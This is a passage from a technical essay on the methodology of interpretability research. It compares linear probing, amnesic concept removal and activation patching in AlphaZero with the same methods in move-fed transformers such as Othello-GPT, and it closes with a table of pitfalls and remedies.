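Both layers contain the same information, and a linear probe without a penalty would score 1 on either. A rise in $r^2$ from one block to the next can therefore come from concentrating a concept in fewer channels rather than from computing it. A layer can also score higher just because its activations are larger, since doubling the channel's value from 1 to 2 has the same effect as halving $\lambda$.

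Convolutions can produce a gradual rise even without a penalty. McGrath and colleagues explain that early blocks can detect a capture of the queen only when the capturing piece is nearby. In a transformer, a single attention head can connect any two tokens. So a concept that appears in block 8 of AlphaZero and layer 3 of a transformer isn't necessarily more advanced in AlphaZero.

One remedy is to train a small probe that reads the 256 activations of one square and uses the same weights for every square, much as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban agent. The probe would have to detect a capturable queen on whichever square it reads, so training on captures on common squares would also improve detection on rare ones. McGrath and colleagues suggest several other methods, including the one in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). This method measures the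 length of the shortest message that could convey the labels to someone who already has the activations. The message is longer if the probe needs many weights or many examples, so the result reflects how hard the concept is to extract as well as the probe's final accuracy.

### Positions the network would not meet

Researchers usually probe Othello-GPT on games like those it was trained on. McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero on human games, which differ from its own. On those games, a network trained on human play would have an advantage over AlphaZero. The fairest design would test both networks on positions from both human games and AlphaZero's self-play games. If each network were probed only on its own kind of game, some concepts would be more common, or easier to detect, in one set than in the other. Belinkov notes that even in language research, few studies have examined how the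 choice of probing data affects results.

Changing the test data can also lower a probe's score even when the representation is just as good. *How High Is 0.6?* shows this in small transformers that estimate an average effect from several noisy studies. When the data became noisier, the probe's $r^2$ for one quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the best score any method could achieve also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe's share of the available gap stayed about the same (0.78 before, 0.82 after).

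In chess and Othello, a perfect probe score is usually possible because the position or the moves determine the answer completely. Karvonen's probe for player skill is an exception, because a few dozen moves can't fully reveal a player's rating. The baseline score, however, changes during a game. After Black's opening move C5 in Othello, a summary that ignores flips is wrong only about D5, so it is right on 63 of 64 squares, or 98.4%. An average over whole games mixes these easy positions with late ones in which many discs have flipped. Calculating the baseline separately for each move number would avoid this.

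The kind of input also affects which positions researchers can test. A board-fed network accepts any arrangement of pieces, and Lovering and colleagues used this to build boards that separate a Hex concept from its usual surroundings. A move-fed transformer can receive a board only as a sequence of moves leading to that board, so researchers cannot directly show it an isolated pattern.

### Removing a concept

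In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether the language model BERT uses the information a probe finds by removing that information. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it used from the activations, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common label, then measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly, with the words visible in its input.

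| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Words predicted after removal (%) | After random deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could detect where phrases start, but removing this information did not hurt the model's performance. They suggest that the model may use the information in earlier layers. This would match the late layers of Othello-GPT, where a probe can recover the board state but editing it has no effect. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, though six is too few to establish that the two are unrelated.

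Deleting random directions would be a much weaker control for AlphaZero than for Othello-GPT. Othello-GPT's board takes up about 128 of 512 dimensions, so deleting 128 random ones is a serious test. For a yes-or-no concept in AlphaZero, each round of deletion would remove one direction out of 16,384, and deleting a few random directions would change almost nothing. A deletion that did harm for reasons unrelated to the concept could therefore look specific to it. A better control would delete directions along which the activations vary as much as they do along the probe's.

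Removing a concept can also fail because the network restores it, which is why Li and colleagues repeated their edits at every later layer. In AlphaZero, skip connections carry the piece positions forward, and later blocks could recompute the concept from them.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) raise a deeper objection in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They prove that a probe that maximises the *margin* (the distance between the dividing line and the nearest examples) can rely on a correlated feature even when the concept's own feature is enough for perfect accuracy.

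For example, suppose a layer has two features, the first for whether the mover can capture the queen and the second for whether the mover is winning. The probe should detect only the capture. The examples with a capture are (1, 1) and (3, −1), and those without are (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The first feature alone separates the two groups with a margin of 1, but the sum of the features, scaled to unit length, separates them with a margin of $\sqrt{2}$, so the probe learns the sum. Deleting that direction turns both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) into (0, 0). A value head that uses only the winning feature would then lose its signal in both cases, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it had been using the queen capture.

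Kumar and colleagues found in experiments on four datasets that stronger correlations caused more of this damage. Their result applies to amnesic probing in particular. Strategic chess concepts are at greater risk than single squares in Othello, because threats, material and king safety all correlate with winning. Squares can be affected too. Karvonen found that deleting one pawn blurred its neighbours. Choosing test positions in which two concepts vary independently would reduce the problem, although the rules of chess don't allow this for every pair.

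### Patching a direction that the network never uses

Activation patching avoids deletion, but replacing only one direction can be misleading. According to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), such a patch can change the output as if it had changed a feature, when it has instead activated a *dormant parallel pathway* that the feature doesn't normally affect.

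Patching can make a network seem to use a feature that it ignores, as an example with two activations shows. The first activation is 1 when the feature is present and −1 when it is absent, but the output ignores it. The second is always 0, and the output copies it. The activations are then (1, 0) with the feature and (−1, 0) without it, and the output is 0 in both cases. If we patch only the diagonal direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, replacing its value when the feature is present with its value when the feature is absent, the activations become (0, −1) and the output drops to −1.

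Replacing both activations would have given (−1, 0) and left the output unchanged. This is a reason to prefer replacing the whole vector for a square, as Jenner and colleagues did in Leela, to editing along a single direction. Schut and colleagues' edits in AlphaZero used single directions, as did most of the edits in Othello-GPT and the chess transformers. A direction fitted only to decode a concept is unlikely to include an activation that never varies, so the danger is greatest when researchers choose a direction for its effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues still allow patching along a single direction, but they hold that it needs additional evidence.

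### What an edit should change

The Othello edits have strong additional evidence because the rules determine in detail what each edit should change. For example, recolouring D5 after the moves C5, C6, D6 should raise the number of legal moves for White from two to six. If a meaningless disturbance kept the two original moves among the network's six highest-ranked moves and picked the other four at random from the remaining 55 empty squares, the chance of getting the correct set would be 1 in 341,055. An accidental pathway might lower the probability of one move, but it is very unlikely to produce the correct list repeatedly.

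No rule determines how a network's play should change when a researcher increases its representation of "king safety". The network might defend, or it might attack because its own king no longer needs protection. Its value estimate should probably rise, but it would also rise if the edit had increased some other feature correlated with winning. An edit with no visible effect is just as hard to interpret, because the network may use the concept but give it little weight in that position.

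This difference comes from the kind of fact a researcher edits, not from how the network was trained. One could remove a knight from AlphaZero's activations and check whether the policy head stops proposing moves for it, as Karvonen did with his chess transformers. Concepts are best tested in positions where the concept requires a particular move. Lovering and colleagues' Hex tests use such positions, since the agent loses unless it completes the bridge. They did not try deleting the bridge direction, which should make the agent miss that reply but still answer other threats correctly.

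### Two alternatives from 2025

Two critiques from 2025 test networks without board probes, but neither test transfers easily to AlphaZero. Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks on new tasks and checked whether the networks treated different move sequences leading to the same board alike. A network that takes the board as input, as AlphaZero does, passes the main part of this test automatically, because those sequences give it the same input apart from the planes for earlier positions and move counts. A more useful version for AlphaZero would compare different boards that have the same expected result and best move.

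Yuan and Søgaard looked for a mapping between the activations of separately trained networks and took a good match as evidence that the networks represent the board in a similar way. Two networks that receive the board as input could match closely for that reason alone, even with random weights, so the method would need a pair of untrained networks as a baseline, just as a probe needs an untrained network.

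### Pitfalls and remedies

| Pitfall | In a move-fed transformer | In a board-fed network | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score has no fixed meaning | An untrained network is a useful floor, but a summary of the moves can beat it | The input already contains the board, and random layers add combinations of squares | Report input and untrained baselines, and for transcripts a floor that ignores flips |
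| The control doesn't measure capacity | Random labels for move tokens are learnable, but the score depends on how well the network preserves the moves | No probe can predict a new random number for each position | Use labels that recur, shuffle within move numbers, or scramble the board and subtract an untrained network's selectivity |
| The labels take the wrong point of view | Colour labels hide a linear representation of owners | The oriented input helps, but left and right swap for Black | Label from the mover's side, or fit separate probes for White and Black |
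| Size and layout affect the score | 512 activations with no spatial layout | A sparsity penalty on 16,384 activations hides concepts spread over squares | Share weights across squares, or measure description length |
| The test positions are unfamiliar | Accuracy on ordinary games can hide errors in unusual ones | Human games differ from the agent's own | Test both networks on both sets of positions |
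| Removal damages other features | Neighbouring squares can overlap | Strategic concepts correlate with winning, and random deletions are too mild a control | Make concepts vary independently, and match the size of control deletions |
| A patch uses a dormant pathway | Possible, but a full list of correct legal moves makes it unlikely | Harder to rule out if the only evidence is a better move or a higher value | Compare with a patch of the whole vector |
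| The expected result is unclear | The rules fix the legal moves after an edit | No rule says what a change in king safety should do | Edit pieces, or use positions in which the concept requires one move |
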